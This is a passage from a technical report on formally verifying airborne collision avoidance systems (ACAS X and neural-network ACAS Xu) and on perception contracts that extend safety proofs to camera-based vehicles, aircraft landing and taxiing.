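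The condition above has to hold at every moment $t$, which suits a proof but is slow to evaluate for billions of states. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived an equivalent list of inequalities by hand from the parabolas and lines that the corners of the cylinder trace. They proved the equivalence in KeYmaera as well.

### Checking the real table against the regions

The theorem covers any system that issues only advisories that are safe in this sense, but it doesn't show that ACAS X is such a system. Jeannin and colleagues checked this for run 13, the version current in 2015, which predates the published standard. Its score table has 648,591,384,375 grid points, one for each combination of the listed values of horizontal distance, relative horizontal motion, relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the previous advisory. They compared the table's advisory at each point with the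 safe region for that advisory.

A point counts as a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the test but another available advisory would pass. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, and with no delay 15.6 billion (2.4%) were. The other 97.7% in the three-second case includes points where no advisory passes, so not all of it was proved safe.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, counted those points separately, for a range of delays and accelerations. They limited this check to the roughly 196 billion points where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", meaning that no action was needed. About 15 billion of these were counterexamples, and no advisory passed at another 10 to 13 billion. By this count, the share of counterexamples is closer to 8%.

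In one case from 2015, the advisory creates the danger. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min and the intruder, 1,200 ft higher and 4,000 ft away, is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 ft/s, so the aircraft meet horizontally after about 22 seconds. Without an advisory, the ownship would then be about 1,000 ft above the intruder. The table issues "do not climb". A pilot who obeys immediately gains only another 155 ft before levelling off, and the intruder descends to within 67 ft of the ownship's altitude. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to a poor estimate in the table of the time until horizontal conflict, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. The developers had independently found a very similar case in simulations.

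The collision in this example also depends on ACAS X never changing its advisory. In practice, ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory or none and issues a stronger one later, to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily. The designers therefore objected that the test for a single advisory was too strict, and many of the counterexamples did not end in a collision when run on the full system.

In response, Jeannin and colleagues introduced *safeable* advisories, which are already safe or can still be made safe by a later advisory. Under this weaker test, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, or at most 0.14% of the table. No advisory was safeable at another 11 to 14 billion points, about 2% of the table.

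Some of the remaining counterexamples involve decisions that a later advisory cannot correct. In one, the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min, and an intruder 300 ft above it is descending at 3,000 ft/min. They are 1,500 ft apart and closing at only 90 ft/s. The table's advisory is to keep descending. After that, even the strongest descent advisory, 2,500 ft/min, fails to keep the ownship clear of the intruder, although a climb advisory at the start would have worked.

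Some counterexamples are harmless advisories, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Passing at every grid point also does not prove the table safe. ACAS X interpolates the scores between grid points, and an advisory can have the best interpolated score in the middle of a cell even if it is best at none of the corners. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison also leaves out encounters with several intruders and the scores that the system adds in flight, for instance near the ground.

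The belief state raises the same difficulty as interpolation. In both cases ACAS X takes a weighted average of table scores, so the advisory it selects for a spread of samples may not be the best one for any of them. Even if the table gave a safe advisory at every exact state, ACAS X could still choose an unsafe one from an uncertain estimate.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

Assuming that the intruder flies straight is a serious restriction, since a pilot who sees another aircraft coming is likely to maneuver. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, remove this restriction by treating the encounter as a two-player game. They assume that the intruder's pilot may decide independently and get in the way, but not that the pilot wants a collision.

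In their vertical model, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration to any value between $-c$ and $c$, as often as it likes. The ownship chooses its acceleration first, without knowing what the intruder will do. They proved, and checked in KeYmaera X, that from within a safe region the ownship has a winning strategy, meaning it can choose its acceleration to avoid a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does.

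To climb away, the ownship accelerates upwards at $a_{lo} + c$, where $a_{lo}$ is the minimum acceleration from the earlier proofs and $c$ is the intruder's maximum acceleration. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards at $c$, the relative acceleration is still $a_{lo}$, so the ownship gains height relative to the intruder at least as fast as on the old nominal trajectory. Once the relative climb rate reaches the target, the ownship keeps accelerating at $c$, which is enough to stop the intruder from catching up. The safe region therefore keeps its shape when written in terms of relative altitudes and speeds.

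This requires the ownship to accelerate hard and keep accelerating. If the intruder can accelerate at $g/4$, the ownship needs $g/2$, twice what the ACAS X developers expect of a pilot following an ordinary advisory. For $c = g/8$, accelerating for twenty seconds adds about 4,800 ft/min to the climb rate, while the strongest ACAS X advisory is to climb at 2,500 ft/min. A gentler strategy might exist, but the proof doesn't provide one.

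Cleaveland and colleagues also model cases where the intruder has limited control over how fast the aircraft close horizontally, and cases where a second advisory can correct the first. All of these results concern whether an escape exists, and they do not show that the ACAS X table would recommend it. They also assume that the ownship knows the intruder's position and velocity, so that only the intruder's acceleration is unknown.

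### Neural networks in place of the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu gives turn advisories, and its table is large for avionics hardware with little memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate an early version of the table, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000. These networks have become a standard test case for verification tools.

The system has seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
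- the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until vertical separation is lost
- the previous advisory

The last two inputs, the time and the previous advisory, select the network. There are nine possible times and five possible previous advisories. Each network receives the other five inputs as numbers. The possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

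*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving properties of these networks. Each network contains 300 *ReLUs*, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If one knew whether each ReLU's input was positive, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm could check the property. But there are $2^{300}$ combinations, too many to try. Reluplex lets some of the ReLU rules be broken temporarily, repairs them one by one as it searches, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. It ends with either an input that violates the property or a proof that none exists.

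Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved, among other things, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of this kind "sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). These properties are open-loop, so they don't cover the rest of the encounter.

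The *Reluplex* experiments also proved a property that bears directly on sensing: for certain inputs, no small change in the input numbers alters the advisory. If the true state is one of those inputs and the estimation error is within the proved range, the network issues the same advisory as it would with perfect sensors. This helps only at the inputs checked, and only if the original advisory was good. The property cannot hold near a boundary between left and right turns, because a small change in the inputs there can switch the advisory.

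### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that these networks prevent collisions in the closed loop. They assumed no sensor noise, an ownship that follows every turn command exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight. Each aircraft keeps a constant speed, between 100 and 1,200 ft/s for the ownship and up to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. A system that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed under the much harder ones it would face in real flight.

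One verification method makes the problem finite by changing the system slightly. Before the network runs, a new step rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid. All states that round to the same grid point then receive the same advisory, which the analyst can find by running the network once. The analyst doesn't need to examine the inside of the network, so its size and type don't matter. But the method depends on having few inputs, because five rounded numbers have a manageable number of combinations and the pixels of a camera image have too many.

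Bak and Tran searched backward from collisions. They divided all states with the aircraft less than 500 ft apart and no vertical separation into 1,267,200 cells. For each cell and each turn command, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This set is exact because a fixed turn rate over one second makes the motion linear in the positions and velocities. They then ran the networks on the grid points in the set, kept only the states from which the networks would have issued that command, and repeated the procedure from those states.

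If the search runs out of earlier states, the networks cannot steer the aircraft into that collision. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the range at which the system becomes active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision.

The first attempt covered all permitted speeds and usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. A longer range might prevent this.

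In a worse case, a fast intruder approaches from behind when the ownship is already clear of its path and would be safe doing nothing. The networks instead command a long series of right turns that bring the ownship back toward that path, and the aircraft pass 254 ft apart.

A third case lasts 159 seconds and has a slow intruder, flying at 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the intruder's direction passes straight behind the ownship, and the angle representing it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause. The case involves no sensor error, but it shows that how a state is represented numerically can introduce a fault.

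Most of the failures involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried restricting its speed. For speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s (about 590 to 710 knots), with positions rounded to 250 ft and speeds to 50 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. That range is faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof covers few aircraft that would carry the system.

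The guarantee fails just below that range. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the original networks have a counterexample in which the ownship flies at 964.1 ft/s. When vertical separation is lost, the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart, only 1.5 ft inside the limit.

The proof applies to the networks with the rounding step included, not to the original networks. That would be acceptable if engineers installed the rounding step in the aircraft, though performance would be somewhat worse. The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second, so it could miss one that happens between checks. If two aircraft fly toward each other, each at 1,200 ft/s, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 ft between checks, while the collision volume is only 1,000 ft across. Bak and Tran describe a standard way to account for the time between checks by enlarging the sets, but the published proof does not use it.

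They also tested how well random simulation finds the same failures. The original evaluation of the networks had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so they ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 unsafe encounters on average. When the aircraft were at different altitudes and the gap shrank over time, the average was 0.07, or about seven in 150 million runs.

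| | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe case, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe case, changing altitude difference | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in an unsafe case, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

Someone relying on the simulations could easily conclude that an ownship at 500 ft/s was safe from this fault. But they drew speeds and angles uniformly from the permitted ranges, so the number of unsafe cases does not estimate how often such cases would occur in real traffic.

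These results all concern networks trained on an early prototype of the ACAS Xu table, so they are not evidence that the standardised system has the same faults.

### Allowing for inexact responses and measurements

Bak and Tran's assumptions are useful for finding faults but too optimistic to guarantee safety. Julian and Kochenderfer instead work forwards from the start of an encounter and use ranges in place of exact values. Parts of ACAS X were not public, so they built two open systems modelled on it. VerticalCAS gives climb and descent advisories, and HorizontalCAS gives turn advisories.

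One method divides the possible states into cells and uses network verification tools, such as Reluplex, to find every advisory that the networks could issue somewhere in each cell. It then computes every cell that the aircraft might occupy one second later. In HorizontalCAS, an ownship told to make a weak left turn may turn at any rate from 1 to 2 degrees per second, and the intruder may turn at up to 1 degree per second either way. The resulting set is deliberately larger than the set of states the aircraft can reach, so if it never includes a near mid-air collision, the system is safe for all behaviour within those ranges.

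Julian and Kochenderfer proved both vertical and horizontal networks safe. When they widened the ranges of acceleration and turn rate, they found potentially unsafe encounters. In some of these cases, they could restore the guarantee by changing the networks' scores in flight or making the system alert more readily.

The models are simpler than ACAS X. HorizontalCAS has fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder, and the VerticalCAS proofs assume an intruder in level flight. Fixed speeds make safety much easier to prove. Bak and Tran's method proved even the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at those two speeds, with rounding, in about a minute. The HorizontalCAS analysis had taken 227 processor-hours, but under looser assumptions about turns and the intruder.

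The VerticalCAS networks and the table they replace give the same advisory 94.9% of the time. A proof about the table therefore does not automatically apply to the networks, even with identical inputs.

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) reports that safety is no longer guaranteed for VerticalCAS if the pilot may be three seconds behind in following advisories. For example, an ownship slightly below the intruder is advised to descend but continues to climb during the delay. Once it is above the intruder, the system reverses its advisory to a climb, but the pilot now starts to follow the old instruction and descends back towards the intruder. To cover such cases, the analysis includes the result of following any advisory from the last three seconds.

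Julian and Kochenderfer name sensor error among the uncertainties their method can incorporate. At a given true state, the network may receive any estimate within the error bound, so the analysis has to include every advisory the network could issue for those estimates. A larger error bound makes more advisories possible in each cell and makes the sets grow faster, so a proof can fail because the error is dangerous or because the overestimate has become too coarse. As in the braking example, the analyst has to supply the error bound.

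The control envelopes of Teuber and colleagues, described earlier, suggest a way to avoid tracking these growing sets over a whole encounter. The safe regions for vertical advisories could serve as the envelope, and one would then only have to prove that the network selects a safe advisory in every state of the invariant set. This check is harder than the ones in *Reluplex*, because the boundaries of the safe regions include parabolas and Reluplex handles only linear conditions. The guarantee would also depend on every assumption behind the regions, including exact knowledge of the state.

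### How much is guaranteed with exact inputs

| Work | What it analyses | Sensors | Pilot or ownship | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues | Vertical advisories, and the ACAS X table at its grid points | Exact | Limited delay, then at least a minimum acceleration | Straight line at constant speed |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Whether an escape exists | Exact position and velocity | Follows the winning strategy | Limited acceleration |
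| Katz, Barrett and colleagues | One run of the prototype ACAS Xu networks | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Bak and Tran | Whole encounters with the prototype networks | Exact, then rounded | Immediate, exact turns | Straight line at constant speed |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | Whole encounters with simplified networks | Exact, with error as an extension | Ranges of acceleration or turn rate | Level flight, or limited turns |

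The safe regions are the strongest result in the table because they cover unlimited time and apply to any system whose advisories stay within them. But the comparison with run 13 shows that ACAS X's advisories did not always stay within them. In closed loop, the prototype ACAS Xu networks do not always avoid collisions across the full range of speeds, even with perfect sensors.

The theorem from the start of this report says that the system stays in a set $R$ when $h = h^*$. None of these works therefore proves it for a complete ACAS X or ACAS Xu as aircraft would carry it. Their proofs cover only particular advisories, speed ranges and kinds of intruder. A perception contract could extend one of those proofs to real sensors, but only within the same limits. In encounters where the prototype networks cause a collision even with perfect inputs, the contract would have to exclude the true observation,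 and better sensors would not help.

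## The view that a guarantee carries over if perception errors stay within proved limits

Engineers can supply the missing premise in two steps. They first prove that the controller keeps the machine safe under every perception error in a stated set. They then show that the real camera and network make only errors in that set. If both steps succeed, the guarantee covers the real machine.

The main attraction is that the proof does not involve the network. The first part involves only the controller, the dynamics and a few numbers, so engineers can use methods that already work for systems without machine learning. Mitra and colleagues consider this the key benefit. The second part needs only the network's outputs and the matching true values, so the network can be any size. A manufacturer that replaces the camera or retrains the network has to repeat only the second part.

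### The contract and the induction proof

A perception contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of observations that perception may return. As before, $R$ is a set of safe states and $E'$ is the range of permitted environments. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance:* $h(x, e) \in M(x)$ for every $x \in R$ and every $e \in E'$.
- *Correctness:* $f(x, g(y)) \in R$ for every $x \in R$ and every $y \in M(x)$.

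Safety follows by induction. Suppose the machine starts at some $x_0 \in R$ and the environment $e_t$ is in $E'$ at every step. Assume that $x_t \in R$.

1. By conformance, the observation $y_t = h(x_t, e_t)$ is in $M(x_t)$.
2. By correctness, the next state $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(y_t))$ is in $R$.

So whenever $x_t$ is in $R$, $x_{t+1}$ is too, and the machine never leaves $R$.

The camera and the weather appear only in the first step, and the controller and the dynamics only in the second. The proof makes no assumption about how errors at different moments are related, so a bearing error may persist for ten seconds or change every second, as long as each observation is in the set. The weather may also change between observations.

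Conformance has to hold only for states in $R$, because at each step of the induction the machine is already in $R$ when the camera takes the next image. The argument is therefore not circular, even though the machine stays in $R$ only if perception conforms.

As defined in the first section, $Y(x)$ is the set of harmless observations at $x$. Correctness means that $M(x)$ lies inside $Y(x)$, and conformance means that $M(x)$ contains everything perception can return at $x$. A larger $M(x)$ therefore makes conformance easier and correctness harder. If perception can return a harmful observation at some state in $R$, no contract can meet both conditions, and engineers have to improve the perception, change the controller or accept a smaller $R$ or $E'$.

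The definition also assumes that the observation depends only on the current state and environment. The estimate from a tracker like the one in ACAS X depends on earlier measurements too. To cover such a tracker, the analyst has to include its memory in the state or make $M(x)$ large enough to contain every estimate that any history could produce.

### One error bound for all states

The simplest contract allows the same error $\varepsilon$ everywhere, so that $M(x)$ contains all observations within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Suppose a car is $x_t$ metres from the lane centre and each steering correction removes a fraction $k$ of the measured distance, where $k$ is between 0 and 1:

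$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k(x_t + e_t), \qquad |e_t| \le \varepsilon$$

Then $|x_{t+1}| \le (1-k)|x_t| + k\varepsilon$. If the car is within $c$ metres of the centre and $c \ge \varepsilon$, it stays within $c$ metres after the correction. An error of up to 0.3 m is therefore harmless if the car has 1 m to spare on each side. A real car also has a heading and a speed, and the feedback loop can amplify errors. But for any stable linear system, the worst deviation that perception errors can cause is $\varepsilon$ times a constant, which engineers can compute from the dynamics and the controller.

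In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2020) developed a method of this kind for designing controllers that use camera images. Miao and colleagues point out that its safety guarantee depends on a simplified, linear model of the vehicle.

*Measurement-robust control barrier functions*, which Dean, Taylor and colleagues introduced in 2021, also apply to nonlinear systems. A barrier function $B(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For dynamics of the form $\dot{x} = F(x) + G(x)u$, it changes at the rate $p(x) + q(x)u$, where $p = \nabla B \cdot F$ and $q = \nabla B \cdot G$. With exact state information, the controller may use any command $u$ that satisfies

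$$p(x) + q(x)u \ \ge\ -\alpha B(x)$$

for a fixed positive number $\alpha$. This lets $B$ decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the machine never crosses the boundary.

If the controller has only an estimate $\hat{x}$ that may be off by $\varepsilon$, the condition becomes stricter:

$$p(\hat{x}) + q(\hat{x})u - \big(a + b\,\|u\|\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha B(\hat{x})$$

with $a = (L_p + \alpha L_B)\,\varepsilon$ and $b = L_q\,\varepsilon$. Each $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function in its subscript can change with $x$. Moving from the estimate to the true state changes $p + \alpha B$ by at most $a$ and $q\,u$ by at most $b\|u\|$. A command that meets the stricter condition at the estimate therefore meets the original one at the true state.

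For example, a robot approaches a wall at a speed $u$ that it sets directly, and it must stay at least 2 m away. With $B = d - 2$ for a distance of $d$ metres and $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the exact condition is $u \le 0.5(d - 2)$, so at 12 m the robot may drive at up to 5 m/s. If the measured distance can be off by up to 3 m, then $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, and the limit at a measured 12 m drops to 3.5 m/s.

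The term $b\|u\|$ matters when the effect of a command depends on the state, as it does with steering. If the length of $q(\hat{x})$ is less than $b$, a stronger command adds more to the possible error than to the guaranteed effect. The method may then be unable to approve any command, even though a safe one exists.

The same premise can support safe reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, which is dangerous on a real machine, so engineers can add a verified monitor that replaces unsafe actions before they are carried out. If the controller learns from images, the monitor still needs obstacle positions, which an object detector can supply. If the detector finds every obstacle and locates it to within a fixed distance, the monitor only has to add that distance to its safety margin, as in the theorem by Mitsch and colleagues for measured positions.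 The learned controller can be arbitrarily complicated because the guarantee depends on the monitor and the detector. But, as in the braking example, no margin protects against an obstacle that the detector misses.

A single bound on perception error must cover the worst error in any state and any permitted weather. According to Mitra and colleagues, this works in fairly constant environments but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more. If a lane detector is off by 1 m at dusk on a wide road, the same 1 m bound would apply at noon in a narrow lane, where the safety proof may not hold with an error that large.

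### Lane keeping with bounds that depend on the state

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, learned a contract that varies with the state. Their main case is a simulated small electric vehicle driving at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. Its perception system uses LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings in camera images, to estimate the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane.

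They divided the possible distances and angles into cells. For each cell, they compared LaneNet's estimates with the true values and fitted a linear formula for the typical estimate, which includes any systematic bias. They then computed how far an estimate could be from this typical value before the controller would break the invariant. The contract for the cell is a ball with a radius just below that distance. Finally, they measured how many estimates from test images fell inside the ball.

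The contract is therefore correct by construction, and the only open question is whether the perception system conforms to it. Hsieh and colleagues also combined the contract with the controller's C code and checked the result with CBMC, a program verifier. This check covers mistakes programmers can make when turning a formula into code.

With the finest division, into 160 cells, more than 90% of test estimates fell inside the ball in several cells. Conformance was higher when the test images showed only two-lane roads than when they also included four-lane and six-lane roads. Conformance was close to zero near the lane centre, the safest place for the vehicle.

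The figures are low at the centre because of the invariant that Hsieh and colleagues first chose, which required that a combined measure of distance and angle never increase. A vehicle that is exactly centred and straight cannot improve on that measure, so almost any estimation error violates the requirement. When they required only that the measure stay below a fixed limit, the problem at the centre disappeared. Conformance remained low in two corners of the range, where the states are actually unsafe. A contract can therefore fail because of how engineers set up the proof, so it is worth trying another invariant before concluding that the network is at fault.

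They found much the same pattern for a farm robot that drives between crop rows. The robot has to stay within 0.38 m of the middle of the row and within 30 degrees of its direction. Its camera images came from simulated fields of corn and tobacco at different stages of growth.

Each cell had at least 300 test images. For independent samples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit for the true conformance $p$ in terms of the measured conformance $\hat{p}$ and the number of samples $n$:

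$$p \ \ge\ \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta$$

For $n = 300$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the true figure is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading this figure as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because they sampled positions and environments uniformly, whereas a vehicle on the road encounters some far more often than others.

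Later contracts take other forms. Miao and colleagues mention decision trees, which Astorga and colleagues learned from images for the same kinds of vehicle. All these contracts start from the true state, which is unavailable while the machine is running. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore describes contracts that start from an estimate and give the errors it may contain, so that the controller can allow for them as it runs.

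### Finding the conditions for a safe landing

Hsieh and colleagues fixed the permitted environments in advance. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues instead searched for them, looking for lighting conditions under which an aircraft can land by camera. A neural network locates known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and angles. The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and must stay inside a series of progressively smaller boxes as it descends.

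Their procedure starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and fits a contract to sampled estimates. The centre of each set follows the typical estimate, and the radius is large enough to include a chosen share of the samples. The procedure then computes all states the aircraft could reach if perception returned any estimate in the contract. If any of these states lie outside the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards lighting conditions with large errors, and fits a new contract.

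After 12 rounds, the computed states all lay inside the boxes. The remaining lighting conditions show that perception was poor in dim and very bright ambient light. It also failed in nearly normal light when the sun was about 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction, because glare hid the points on the runway. In dimmer light, the same sun angles helped because the sun added the missing brightness.

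Li and colleagues then ran simulations with the actual perception software. They did the same for a drone that flies through a series of gates in varying levels of fog and light, estimating its position from camera images.

| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Samples inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates inside the contract during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe flights in the accepted conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
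| Unsafe flights in the rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The procedure separated safe conditions from unsafe ones. For a different group of starting positions in the landing case, it predicted that certain starts and lighting conditions would be unsafe, and all 30 simulated landings under those conditions failed.

The safe flights are weaker evidence for the guarantee. The induction proof requires every estimate to be inside the contract, but Li and colleagues aimed for 90% of estimates in the landing case and 70% for the drone. Of about 30,000 estimates in the 30 landings, 410 were outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. One landing left the computed set of reachable states, although it stayed inside the boxes. These aircraft landed safely partly because the controller tolerated estimates that the contract excludes, and the proof does not cover this tolerance. Thirty safe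 landings are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10%.

A smaller statistical problem is that the published procedure fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance, while Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract fixed before sampling. With roughly 40,000 samples in the landing case, this probably makes little difference, and the separate simulations gave a higher figure.

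The drone also illustrates the difficulty with memory. Its position estimate comes from a particle filter, which combines the current image with earlier estimates, so the error depends on the path the drone has flown. For this reason, Li and colleagues took their samples along the planned route. The measured conformance may not apply if the drone strays from that route, for instance after a gust.

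### Deriving the requirement from the controller: the taxiing case

Engineers can also derive the requirement on perception without any images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues do this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along an airport taxiway.

A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway ahead, and TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network from Boeing, estimates two numbers from the picture. The *cross-track error* is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the *heading error* is its angle to the line in degrees. The controller uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it, because a larger angle would be hard to correct.

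Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the aircraft's position and heading into ranges. The coarsest version has three positions (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 m from the line) and three headings (left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees). They model the controller and the aircraft as a *labelled transition system*, a finite set of states and the permitted moves between them. If the estimates of position and heading are always correct, this model never reaches an unsafe state.

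The model initially lets the network return any estimate at any time. An algorithm then finds and removes all sequences of estimates that could lead to an unsafe state. The remaining sequences define the *weakest assumption*, and any network that satisfies it is safe in this model. The weakest assumption rules out no safe sequences, whereas an ordinary contract might demand more accuracy than the controller needs.

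Suppose that the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. Only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. The controller turns left for exactly three of the nine possible estimates:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Pointing right | Yes |
| Centre | Pointing right | Position wrong |
| Right | Straight | Heading wrong |

In this state, the network must return one of these three estimates, because the other six lead the aircraft off the taxiway or past the 35-degree limit. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, all nine estimates are harmless for the next step. But an estimate that makes the controller turn right takes the aircraft directly into the state above, where only three estimates are safe.

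A perception contract is a list of such requirements, one for each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that meets all of them also satisfies the weakest assumption. The calculation remains manageable with finer divisions of position and heading. Using 101 ranges for position and three for heading gives 303 possible estimates. The model of the controller and the aircraft then has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301, and the computation took about 82 seconds.

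The model is much simpler than a real aircraft. In the coarse version, a left or right turn changes the heading by one range, going straight leaves it unchanged, and the aircraft may move sideways by one range per step. The requirements are reliable only if this model is accurate, because an aircraft that turns more slowly than the model assumes could leave the taxiway even after a correct estimate.

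Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates, since the true position isn't available on board. They estimated how often TaxiNet would violate it, using error rates measured on 11,108 images. The probability of at least one violation approaches 1 the longer the aircraft taxis, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. TaxiNet can violate this assumption without the aircraft leaving the taxiway, because an assumption about estimates alone has to exclude some sequences that would be recognized as harmless if the true position were known.

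TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025). These figures differ from conformance rates, since two of the three permitted estimates in the table are partly wrong. Still, a network that gets the heading wrong in almost half of the dark images is unlikely to meet the requirements at every step of a night-time run.

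### Choosing a path where errors are small

In the work so far, the error bound serves to check a controller that already exists. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, use a state-dependent bound to design the controller and the path together. Their method first compresses a camera image, of 512 by 512 pixels in the simulated driving and flying tasks, into a few numbers $y^r$. It uses a pretrained vision network, DINOv2, and a learned projection for this. It then models these numbers as a linear function of the state plus an error:

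$$y^r = Cx + \text{error}, \qquad |\text{error}| \le b(x)$$

The bound $b(x)$ is a polynomial that Leeman and colleagues fit to measured errors. It can be small where the camera has a clear view and large where something blocks the view.

The planner uses *system level synthesis*, which optimises the closed loop's response to disturbances directly. For each future step, it calculates the largest combined effect that earlier disturbances and perception errors could have on the position, and keeps the planned path at least that far from every obstacle. Perception errors add more to this distance where $b(x)$ is large, which favours paths that avoid those places. In a simulated car park with an obstructed area in the middle, the car drove around the obstruction, while a comparison method that planned as if its observations were perfect spent longer inside it. The QMDP method in ACAS X assigns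 no value to this kind of information-gathering.

Leeman and colleagues prove that the system meets all its constraints if the error bounds hold. It violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 simulated runs with the car. The rate was 6.5% for the comparison method and 56% for another method that sought information but kept no safety margins. A simulated quadrotor with a camera had no violations. A real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, stayed within the computed limits in all three runs in an office.

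The fitted bound does not cover every error, so the violations with the car are not surprising. Leeman and colleagues tested the bound at 500 random states. When fitted to 50 measurements, it covered the actual error at 91.4% of the states, and when fitted to 500, it covered 99%. Using 1,500 measurements did not improve on this. The fitting procedure allows some measured errors to exceed the bound so that it can be tighter elsewhere, which may explain why coverage stayed below 100%. They describe the bound as most reliable near the conditions where they collected the data, and they recommend refitting it for each new environment.

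The guarantee also covers only the length of the car's plan, which was 30 steps of 0.15 seconds, or 4.5 seconds. A guarantee based on an invariant set, as in the induction proof, has no time limit, but an invariant set is harder to find for a system with many state variables.

### Whether anyone can prove conformance

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can prove conformance for a real camera, because no formula defines the true state in terms of pixels, as the first section explained. Mitra and colleagues, several of whom developed these contracts, acknowledge the objection. Păsăreanu and colleagues also call a formal check of this half of the argument infeasible, because the network is complex and the sensor and its surroundings are hard to model.

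Engineers therefore test conformance on images for which they know the true state. One counterexample is enough to refute the condition, but testing a finite number of images cannot prove it for every state and environment. The tests also cover only the variations that engineers thought to include. The published landing tests vary the ambient light and the position of the sun, so even perfect conformance would not show that the condition holds with dirt on the lens or skid marks on the runway.

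Supporters reply that a contract at least defines what the tests have to show. Without one, a developer may know that a lane detector has an average error of 10 cm but not whether that is good enough. A contract gives every labelled image a clear pass or fail, and testers can check the network without running the whole vehicle. They can get the true values easily in a simulator and, at greater cost, on an instrumented test track. They can also see where a failure occurred and investigate its cause, such as glare at particular sun angles. As the taxiing example shows, the contract can be looser than an ordinary accuracy requirement, so developers can concentrate on the errors that matter.

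This reply seems right to me, but it means the safety proof holds only if perception errors stay within the proved limits, and whether they do can only be estimated statistically.

The conformance rates published so far are also too low for the theorem to apply over a whole journey. Even if 99% of estimates meet the contract, a controller that receives ten estimates per second gets one that violates it every ten seconds on average.

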